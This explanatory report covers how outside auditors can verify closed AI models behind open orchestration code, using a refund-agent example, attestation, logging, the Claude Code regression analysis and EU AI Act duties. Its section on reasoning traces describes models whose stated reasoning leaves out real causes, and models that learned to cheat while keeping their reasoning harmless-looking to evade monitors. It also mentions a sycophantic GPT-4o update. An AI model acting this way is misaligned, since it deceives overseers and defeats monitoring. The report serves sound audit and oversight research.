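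The refund example shows why. Suppose the provider has a cheaper model that refuses 13% of honest claims, while the original refuses 10%. If the cheaper model handles every claim, the consumer group needs 1,770 claims from each period to detect the change. If it handles a random tenth of them, the overall refusal rate rises only to 10.3%, and the group needs about 159,000 from each period. Dividing the effect by ten means the test needs about 90 times as many claims. More sensitive tests need less data to begin with, but their requirements grow in the same way, so a provider can still choose a share so small that the auditor can't collect enough data to detect it. Diverting fewer claims saves the provider less money, which weakens its incentive, but customers whose claims go to the cheaper model still face the higher refusal rate.

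### What a provider could supply

External tests can't establish which model decided a particular claim. A provider could supply stronger evidence, and the main proposals for doing so differ in how much trust they require and how much they cost.

The most practical method is attestation. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. At startup, the environment records a fingerprint of the weights and the serving software. It signs each reply with a key that the hardware ties to that fingerprint. The shop's orchestration code would save the signature in the log. In September the auditor could check that the fingerprint still matches the one from March, without seeing the weights. The ombudsman could check which configuration refused the coffee machine claim, something no statistical test can show.

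Attestation would also defeat the diluted substitution described above, because every reply from the cheaper model would carry a different fingerprint. The auditor still has to trust the hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis note that she also has to trust the provider to set the system up honestly, and that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

Attestation proves that the same program ran, but that program may treat some requests differently. If the attested software included a hidden safeguard, every signature would still be valid. Somebody would have to inspect the software once, under confidentiality if necessary, before an auditor could learn much from its fingerprint. Any alteration also produces a new fingerprint, so attestation could be as uninformative as OpenAI's system fingerprints unless the provider published a list of approved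 configurations and gave a reason for treating them as equivalent.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues suggested for checking secret decision rules, let the auditor rely on mathematics instead of on the hardware or the provider's honesty. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and proves that each reply came from that model. For now, these proofs take too long to be practical. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion parameters, but Chauvin and colleagues report that each proof took several minutes. At three minutes each, the four calls in the coffee machine claim would need 12 minutes of proving, and a leading commercial model is probably much larger. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs much less computation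 because it checks a compact summary of the calculation, but like zero-knowledge proofs, it needs the provider to take part.

A provider could instead give an auditor a reference copy of the model, or supervised access to one that it promises not to alter. The rank-based test would then work on a closed model. With the same random seed, she could also compare individual replies token by token, a technique that Chauvin and colleagues mention when discussing related work. The copy would have to include the hidden prompts and filters, or the test would detect their absence. She could then check the live service without relying on the provider's word, but the provider would have to share its most valuable secret, so this option is probably limited to regulators and a few approved assessors. The copy would also let her repeat old tests after the provider had retired the model.

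| Evidence | What the auditor has to trust | Main cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The hardware, and the provider's initial setup | Special hardware, engineering and management of keys | Technically possible, but AI services lack the key-management infrastructure it needs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, and the published commitment | Minutes of computing for each reply, even with modest models | Active research |
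| Reference copy | That the copy is complete and stays unaltered | Security, and machines to run the copy | Some auditors get access before a model's release; lasting access would extend this |

In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis judged that only attestation can deal with a provider that has a reason to conceal a change. They expect regulators to need it for high-stakes decisions and recommend outside monitoring for everything else. The shop can't install any of these protections on the provider's servers, but it can ask for them when it chooses a provider. Until a provider agrees, the auditor can keep her March samples, monitor the model cheaply and repeat the full refund test after an alarm.

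## What the logs show and what they leave out

Statistical tests can't settle the dispute over the cracked coffee machine, so the ombudsman depends on the shop's log of that run.

### What a log can hold

The refund agent's code can record everything that passes through it:

- the full text of each request to the provider, with the prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any images
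- the settings sent with the request, such as the model's name and how much the model should reason
- the provider's whole response, with its token counts and encrypted blocks
- every tool call, its arguments and its result
- each decision by the code or by staff, such as an approval, a blocked call or a second attempt
- the time of each event and the version of the code in use

If the agent passes part of its work to another model, the log should record that model's name too. InfoQ mentions complaints that Claude Code gives tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that this shows only in Claude Code's detailed logging mode.

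The log can't include what the provider never sends, such as hidden instructions, filters, routing and the model's full reasoning. It may also differ from what the model received. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that each Claude model can read the reasoning of only certain other models, and that the API drops the rest without an error. If the refund agent switched models halfway through a claim, its log could show that the shop sent the earlier reasoning even though the new model never received it. OpenAI also removes reasoning in some cases, but its response can include the reason for the removal, so the shop should save that field.

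### Completeness, integrity and faithfulness

Suppose the customer insists she attached a photo of the crack, and the shop replies that its agent refused the claim because it had no evidence of damage. The ombudsman can ask three questions about the log.

A log is complete for a given question if it contains everything needed to answer it. If the shop's program saves text but discards images, the ombudsman can read the customer's message but can't tell whether a photo reached the model. Even a log of hundreds of pages would be incomplete for that question.

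A log has integrity if nobody could have changed it without leaving evidence. The shop has a motive to delete the photo, so the ombudsman needs more than its word. A common protection is a hash chain, in which the program calculates a hash for each entry k from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(k) = hash(entry k, h(k − 1))

If someone edits the third entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. But the shop runs the program and could recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the shop has to hold a recent hash. Publishing the log also helps, because anyone who copied it before the dispute can compare the two versions. A hash chain can't reveal a run that the shop never recorded, such as an earlier attempt at the same claim that ended in a refund. The provider's bill is a partial check on this, since it would include the calls from the missing run.

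A log entry is faithful if it correctly represents what happened. Tool calls are easy to log faithfully because the code can record the same text it acts on. A reasoning trace is faithful only if it reflects what caused the model's answer. The trace might give a lack of evidence as the reason when the customer's poor spelling determined the answer. The shop could therefore keep a complete log, never alter it, and still give the ombudsman a false explanation in good faith.

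### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller set of criteria, based on the verdict an audit has to produce. That verdict identifies an action, its context, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. Each part of the verdict depends on its own condition.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the refund log could fail it |
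|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records that the agent looked up the order, but not what the look-up returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier refund request that a member of staff rejected |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It doesn't show that a second agent judged the photo |
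| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The shop can edit the database without leaving a trace |

For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied with the rule, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the record is always insufficient, however many events it contains. Suppose the shop's log includes a $240 refund but never records approvals. The insurer then can't tell whether the shop followed its own $200 rule. Adding an approval field takes little work if the shop does it in advance, but nobody can add it afterwards.

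They also grade log integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash chain links them, and at level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify them. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

All of this applies to rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that approval must come before payment, but a machine can't check whether the refusal was fair in the same way. The framework also deliberately leaves out the model's internal states, so the log of an agent that meets all five conditions might still not explain the refusal.

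To find out how far open projects fall short, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six of them, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, by a security tool called Agent Audit. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers use these security findings as a proxy for the quality of an agent's records, reasoning that an insecure agent is unlikely to keep trustworthy ones. That is reasonable up to a point, since an agent that can run any command may be able to edit its own log. But a coding agent has to run commands that the model wrote, so some findings may describe the product working as intended. Only 134 findings were in Agent Audit's highest confidence tier. The scan also doesn't show whether any of the six projects logs approvals or tool results, so an auditor would have to read the code to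 find out.

Keeping good records doesn't seem to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to reply.

### An analysis of 6,852 sessions

One large public attempt to learn about a model from an agent's logs began in early April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become much worse at complex engineering work. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files that Claude Code saved on the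 user's computer between 30 January and 1 April. The files contain 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
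| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimates how much the model was reasoning, although the text of the reasoning disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March. Each reasoning block still had a signature, a long string containing an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In 7,146 older blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The published figures imply about 0.38 characters of text per character of signature. For example, a signature of 1,560 characters corresponds to 589 characters of text. By this method, the estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

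This is a clever way to get evidence from a block that nobody outside Anthropic can read. The absolute figures probably describe summaries, because Anthropic was already returning only summaries of its models' reasoning. The fall in the figures is more informative than the figures, because the signature contains the full reasoning.

Claude itself did the analysis and wrote the report, which ends with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". That should make readers cautious about its interpretations. The counts are less of a worry, because anyone with the files could repeat them with a short script. What they can be compared with is a bigger problem:

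- The percentages imply that the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the bad one.
- The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first week and the second, while the work was supposedly still going well. The kind of task evidently matters a lot.
- In early March, the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more.
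- A script that blocked the agent from stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user had written the script in response to that very behaviour, so the zero means little.

The logs were also incomplete. Claude had deleted most of those from January. The report's February figures are 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 API requests, although almost every prompt needs at least one request. Most of February's requests must therefore be missing from the count, which makes the report's claim that requests rose 80-fold in March unreliable.

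Even so, four separate measures moved in the same direction by large amounts, and many other users had noticed a decline. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Anthropic's explanation

The report's main suspicion was that quality had dropped at the same time as the reasoning was hidden. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that hiding the text was "a UI-only change" and did not affect how much the model reasoned. He added that Claude, when analysing logs without the reasoning text, might not have detected that the reasoning still took place. This is a fair objection to the report's headline, but not to its estimates of reasoning length, which came from the signatures. Cherny accepted that two other changes could have affected those estimates. Claude Code had switched on 9 February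 to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium in early March.

A few hours later, again as bcherny, he reported on five sessions that another user had submitted. All had run at high effort, so the new default hadn't caused the errors. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details such as a version number, and it had been right on turns with deep reasoning. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off, but the user who had submitted the sessions still got poor results after doing so.

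Anthropic published its full account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. In it, Anthropic lists three changes and states that its API was unaffected.

On 4 March, the program began requesting medium effort by default because high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to freeze. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume introduced a fault. The program was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

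On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. The instruction reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

These problems had made Claude seem less intelligent to users, some of whom told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. But the orchestration code was sending the models worse requests, and the models themselves were not to blame, as Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025, by contrast, were on its servers. A shop whose own program called the API directly would have avoided all three problems, while one that had built its refund agent on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, would have had them too.

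The three changes don't fully explain Vanik's data. His logs end on 1 April, before the length limit took effect, and the caching fault could have affected only their last week. The number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. For February, then, the dates don't support InfoQ's judgment that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. Adaptive thinking is a better explanation, perhaps together with a change in the kind of work. Its effect is hard to attribute to the program or the model alone, because the program turned it on and the model then set how much to reason.

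The analysis could have gone further with better records. It doesn't break down its results by effort setting or Claude Code version, so it can't separate the effects of one change from those of another.

### What open code would have exposed

Claude Code's source was not officially public, so most users could only guess at these causes. The table shows what they could have found with access to the code or a log of the full requests.

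| Change | In public code | In a log of full requests | Why Anthropic's tests did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, 4 March–7 April | A new default, visible at once | The word "medium" in each request | They showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic thought worth the saving in time |
| Caching fault, 26 March–10 April | The fault, if a reader recognised it | An instruction on every turn to discard earlier reasoning | It needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments masked it |
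| Length limit, 16–20 April | A new sentence in the prompt, visible at once | The same sentence | The set of tests was too narrow |

Open code would therefore have exposed the first and third changes immediately, but not how much harm they did. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a problem, and found a 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider range of tests. Users could have learned about the effort setting without the code, because Anthropic had announced it in a dialog, though at least one commenter under bcherny's reply missed the dialog and lost about a day's work.

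The caching fault suggests that open code would not reveal every bug, since it got past several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its review tool, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug with the help of related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Volunteers reading a public repository might have done better, because there would have been more of them and they would have known the symptoms. A request log would have been more direct evidence, since someone comparing two successive requests could have seen the instruction to discard the earlier reasoning.

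Anthropic's staff also used the product differently from its customers. The company describes sessions left idle as a corner case, but Willison had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Many employees ran internal builds, and a server-side experiment limited to staff made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to test every prompt change on each model.

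InfoQ reports that after Anthropic announced it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user claimed the instructions were still in the prompt. Anyone could have checked that claim in a minute if the prompt had been public. People had already tried to answer such questions by reading Claude Code's deliberately scrambled program. In *Claude Code*, Willison mentions looking at it to see whether "ultrathink", a word that makes Claude reason for longer, was a feature of the model or of the program.

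### Why the reasoning is missing

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began returning summaries and, in *Extended thinking*, told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. According to the company's current guide, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and on recent models the API omits the summary unless the developer requests it. The refund agent's developer therefore has to turn summaries on before a dispute arises. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the program's logs to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. McCanna advises developers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

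Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary. The ombudsman is therefore reading one closed model's summary of another's reasoning. The developer can't rely on asking for the reasoning in the answer instead, because several Claude models may refuse such a request, and the API then labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

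OpenAI follows much the same policy. It doesn't return raw reasoning, and developers have to request summaries and may first have to verify their organisation's identity. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirms that the o3 model sometimes left out its summary even when asked for one, particularly when a request included tools, as agents' requests do. By the time of that reply, OpenAI had improved the feature for GPT-5. Its API also reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an auditor can track that number over time instead of estimating it from an encrypted block, as Vanik did.

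The companies give only brief reasons. Anthropic's guide mentions "preventing misuse". OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning as safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Another reason to leave out summaries is that the answer can start sooner. The companies also have a commercial interest in preventing copying, since a model's reasoning is useful training material for a competitor whether or not it explains the model's answers.

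Encrypted blocks also make it risky to publish logs. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues read the hidden reasoning through a flaw that the providers have since fixed. They found that it was about five times as long as its summary and that published logs contained passwords and personal data that the logs' owners couldn't see. The shop should remove the encrypted blocks from the logs it publishes. It has reason to keep them in its private copy, because a regulator with power over the provider might one day be able to have them decrypted.

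### Whether visible reasoning explains the answer

Even the full text might not explain the refusal. A standard experiment tests this by giving a model a question with a hint about the answer, confirming that the model used the hint, and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which a commenter quotes below bcherny's reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may differ. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier findings that how faithfully a model's reasoning reflects what influenced its answer depends on the combination of model and task, and that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than others.

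The consumer group could run a similar experiment on the refund agent by adding a staff note, such as "this customer complains a lot", to some test orders and leaving the rest of each claim unchanged. If refusals rose but the summaries never mentioned the note, the summaries would be leaving out a cause. The group couldn't tell whether the model had omitted the note from its reasoning or the summarising model had dropped it. But it would know that the note affected refusals, which the summaries alone wouldn't have shown.

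A model's reasoning seems to be more reliable when the task requires it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model couldn't perform well without it, and another that found "performative" reasoning, where the model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of reasoning to task difficulty. If this holds for the refund agent, the ombudsman has less reason to trust its reasoning, because deciding whether to refund a coffee machine is easy for a modern model. However, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, models often reached the right answer through invalid steps, and did so more often as the problems got harder.

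Reasoning may be useful even when it isn't a full explanation, because a monitor that reads it for signs of cheating needs only enough of a clue to raise an alarm. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites research that found most leading models fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor this way. It also cites evidence that training can remove these clues. When developers penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, it learned to cheat while its reasoning looked harmless. An auditor can't see whether a closed model's provider has trained it this way.

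Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on another. They studied three open-weight models. On a task about security flaws, they found internal activity that represented the relevant information and influenced the answers, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result, even with access to the reference answer. On another task, a hint from an authority swayed the model. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact cause.

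Researchers can check faithfulness directly by comparing the text with what happens inside the model, as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) does. Only the provider could do this for the shop's closed model.

The ombudsman can still check any facts the reasoning relies on. If the summary gives "no photo attached" as the reason for the refusal, a complete log will show whether the request to the provider contained a photo. If it did, the stated reason is wrong, whatever caused the refusal, and the ombudsman can tell the shop to reconsider the claim.

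## What the law counts as transparency

The shop chose to publish its agent's code, prompt and logs, and it could stop at any time. An auditor can count only on what the law makes companies disclose. In the European Union, the main law on this is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than engineers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market, or puts the system into service, under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The refund agent therefore has two providers, the company that supplies the model and the shop that built the system around it. The shop is also the deployer. From here on, "model provider"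 means the company that serves the model.

### Traceability, explanation and notice

The Act defines transparency in Recital 27, part of a non-binding preamble that explains the law's aims. Under this definition, AI systems should be traceable and explainable, people should know when they are dealing with one, deployers should know what it can and can't do, and those it affects should know their rights. This is closer to what the customer with the cracked coffee machine wanted than to what the shop meant by calling its agent transparent.

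Article 13 makes part of this a binding duty for high-risk systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, human oversight arrangements and any changes its provider planned in advance. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable".

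Neither text mentions publishing code. A company could comply while keeping its code secret, and would fall short even with all its code public if nobody had measured the system's accuracy. Article 13 also protects deployers, not outside auditors, so a company that builds an agent for its own use is writing the instructions for itself.

Article 74 of the Act lets a national authority demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if the authority needs it to judge compliance and has exhausted other tests and documents.

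No company has to meet Article 13 yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late, according to the recitals in the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

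Annex III doesn't list shop refunds, so these rules won't apply to the refund agent even then. Article 50 does apply, and it requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Commission adopted guidelines on this duty in July 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they require an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The customer is therefore entitled to know that the shop's AI agent handled her claim, but the Act doesn't entitle her to know why the agent refused it.

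### Duties that involve the model

Three sets of rules might reveal a silent change, and the logging rule comes closest to mentioning one. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help to identify a possible "substantial modification", a legal term for some changes to an approved system. An update on the model provider's servers could be such an event, but the operator's program can't record it without receiving information about it. The program could record a version number, or better still an attestation, if the model provider sent one with each reply.

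Companies must normally keep these logs for at least six months. A regulator who arrives in late September could find that an operator has lawfully deleted its logs from early March.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles and careless oversight. Those failures are a good reason to keep better logs, but the legal argument is weaker. Article 12 requires a record of the people who checked a result only for certain biometric systems, which suggests that lawmakers considered such a rule and limited it.

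Model providers have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must give companies that build on their models documentation that explains what the models can and can't do, and keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence
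- its architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software and other technical means needed to integrate it
- information about the data used for training and testing, including where it came from

Makers of closed models rarely publish some of this information. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a small shop may not receive much more than the public documentation. The list doesn't include hidden instructions, filters, routing or notice of changes.

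A provider can keep its documentation up to date without telling anyone that the model has changed. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, probably did not change its tasks, licence, formats or size. A document with the minimum contents could have stayed accurate throughout that week, except perhaps for its entry on training data. An update that greatly changed the model's abilities would be harder to leave out, because the documentation has to give builders a good understanding of those abilities.

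The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines widen the gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines treat a model as the same model from its first large training run onwards, unless another company significantly modifies it. Two versions that an assessor would test separately can therefore legally be one model. The Commission adds in its questions and answers on the guidelines that an outside company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Writing orchestration code uses no training compute, so it doesn't make a company the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

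The third set of rules concerns substantial modification of a high-risk system. Before such a system enters service, its provider has to carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sets out the definition of a modification that makes a new assessment necessary. In short form, a later change is substantial if

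the assessment did not foresee it, AND (it affects compliance OR it alters the system's intended purpose).

This definition doesn't depend on who made the change or whether the system's provider knew about it, so an undisclosed change to the model can count. But the rule only imposes a duty to reassess, not to inform. Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies in an AI supply chain should notify each other of modifications, and sees no direct duty on an outside modifier to tell the system's original provider.

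None of these rules expressly requires a model provider to announce a change to its model. The best legal way to get such notice is through a contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give so that the system's provider can comply with the Act. Notice of changes seems to be necessary information, because a company can't monitor its system properly if an important part may change without its knowledge.

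The Omnibus strengthened this rule. Article 25(4) now names AI models among the things suppliers provide, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the European Parliament's negotiators had pushed for changes of this kind. The Act still leaves the contents of the agreement to the parties, and a shop that clicks "accept" on a large company's standard terms has little chance to negotiate them.

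### Whether open code earns an exemption

The Act has several exemptions for open-source work. Whether they cover open orchestration code that calls a closed model depends on the clause.

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless the system is high-risk, prohibited by the Act, or covered by Article 50. Whether the Act applies to an open system therefore depends partly on its risk class, as Hartnett notes in *State of Open* (2024). The law firm Orrick's guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exception surprisingly limited, and the French consultancy inno3 considers it largely formal. The refund agent writes to customers, so Article 50 covers it and the exclusion doesn't apply, whatever licence the code has.

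An agent that only tidies the shop's stock records would avoid that problem, but its published code looks more like one component of an AI system than a whole system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs. In this agent the model does the inferring, and nobody has released the model under an open licence. A developer could reply that the program is the system and the model is only a service it calls. That argument is more persuasive for a program like OpenClaw, which can also run a local model. The answer makes little difference, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on a stock-keeping agent.

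Article 25(4) has a more useful exemption. People who make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign agreements with companies that build high-risk systems from them. This covers most volunteers who write orchestration code, and it is reasonable because the companies can read the code themselves. The exemption excludes general-purpose models, even those with open weights, so the provider of a closed model must still sign an agreement even if the code around the model is open.

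Under Recital 103, the open-source exceptions do not cover components that companies monetise, for example by selling related services. It is unclear whether this excludes Codex, whose publisher sells access to the models that run in it.

Article 53(2) exempts some model providers from the documentation duties. The model's licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. The European Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model. Models that pose systemic risk under the Act never qualify. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A closed model fails the licence condition. The shop doesn't need the exemption, because it doesn't provide a model.

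When open orchestration code is built around a closed model, the exemption therefore covers only the people who publish the code. This makes sense if publication substitutes for documentation, since published code can replace only documents about the code.

### An agent that screens job applications

Suppose the shop belongs to a retail chain that adapts the refund agent to screen job applications. The loop stays the same, and the model is still closed. The new tools open an application, record a score out of 100 and send an email. The $200 rule is replaced by a rule that no rejection can go out until a member of staff has approved it.

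The new agent is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this to filtering tools whose scores are the main basis for the decision. A system that only prepares material for a human can be exempt, but one that makes a specific recommendation can't, so staff approval alone wouldn't exempt the chain's agent. Dividing the work between several agents wouldn't avoid the rules either, because the draft covers linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts would not be high-risk.

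The chain, not the model provider, is the provider of this high-risk system. In an almost identical example from Schnurr, a company sends CVs and a job description through an API to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the product a high-risk purpose.

For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The table shows which parts could be documented from the chain's own code and tests.

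| Requirement | What the chain can document alone | What it needs from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | What the agent's tools can do and how staff might misuse it | The model's known limitations and failures |
| Data (Article 10) | The applications it used for testing | The type and origin of the model's training data |
| Logging (Article 12) | Requests, replies, tool calls, approvals and code versions | A dated record of changes to the serving configuration |
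| Instructions (Article 13) | The agent's purpose, measured accuracy and cut-off score | Anything that helps staff to interpret a score |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The approval rule, and how often staff overturn a score | Very little |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Error rates for each group of applicants on given dates | Whether the tested version is still running, and how it is protected |
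| Later monitoring (Article 72) | Repeated tests and complaints | Prompt notice of changes and incidents |

Open code is most useful for logging and oversight, because the code determines both. The accuracy figures are harder to keep valid because, however carefully the chain measures them, they are bound, in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense, only while the model's name refers to the same configuration.

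The model provider may also refuse to take part. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider of an AI system to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing when another company turns that system into a high-risk one. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out, but *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they know about such a use and have accepted it. On that reading, a company that ignored a ban on recruitment in its model provider's terms would have all the high-risk duties but no right to the provider's help.

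A rejected applicant gets more from the Act than the refund customer does. The chain has to tell her that it uses the agent. If the decision significantly affects her, Article 86 also entitles her to a clear explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. The chain might meet this requirement by telling her that the agent scored her at 54, that the cut-off was 60 and that a manager confirmed the rejection, without explaining why the model gave her that score.

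### When the model changes after the assessment

The chain assesses its agent in January 2028 and finds that it shortlists 30% of qualified women and 31% of qualified men. In April, the model provider updates the model without notice, and the agent now shortlists 24% of qualified women. The code, the prompt and the model's name have not changed.

The chain has to discover this for itself. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about

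n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 850

applications from qualified women in each period. A chain that hires a few hundred people a year would need a stored set of test applications, because its real ones would take too long to accumulate.

Once those in the chain know about the change, they have to decide whether it was substantial. The agent's purpose is the same, so the answer depends on whether the update affected compliance and whether the January assessment had foreseen it. A new seven-point gap between men and women very probably affects compliance. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment system and accuracy shifts, and treats it as an open question that depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

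This gives the chain a reason to anticipate as much as possible. It could write in January that the model provider may update the model at any time, and then claim that it had foreseen every change. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. But writing a sentence that covers every change doesn't assess any of them. A more defensible plan would specify a test and a limit. For example, the chain could rerun its stored applications every month and suspend the agent if the gap exceeds three points. The April update would then fall outside the plan.

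If the change is substantial, the agent legally counts as a new system and the chain must assess it again, though it may not have to repeat everything. Under the EU's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules that Schnurr applies to AI, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. The approval rule is a code guarantee, so its part of the assessment would remain valid, but the accuracy and bias tests would have to be repeated.

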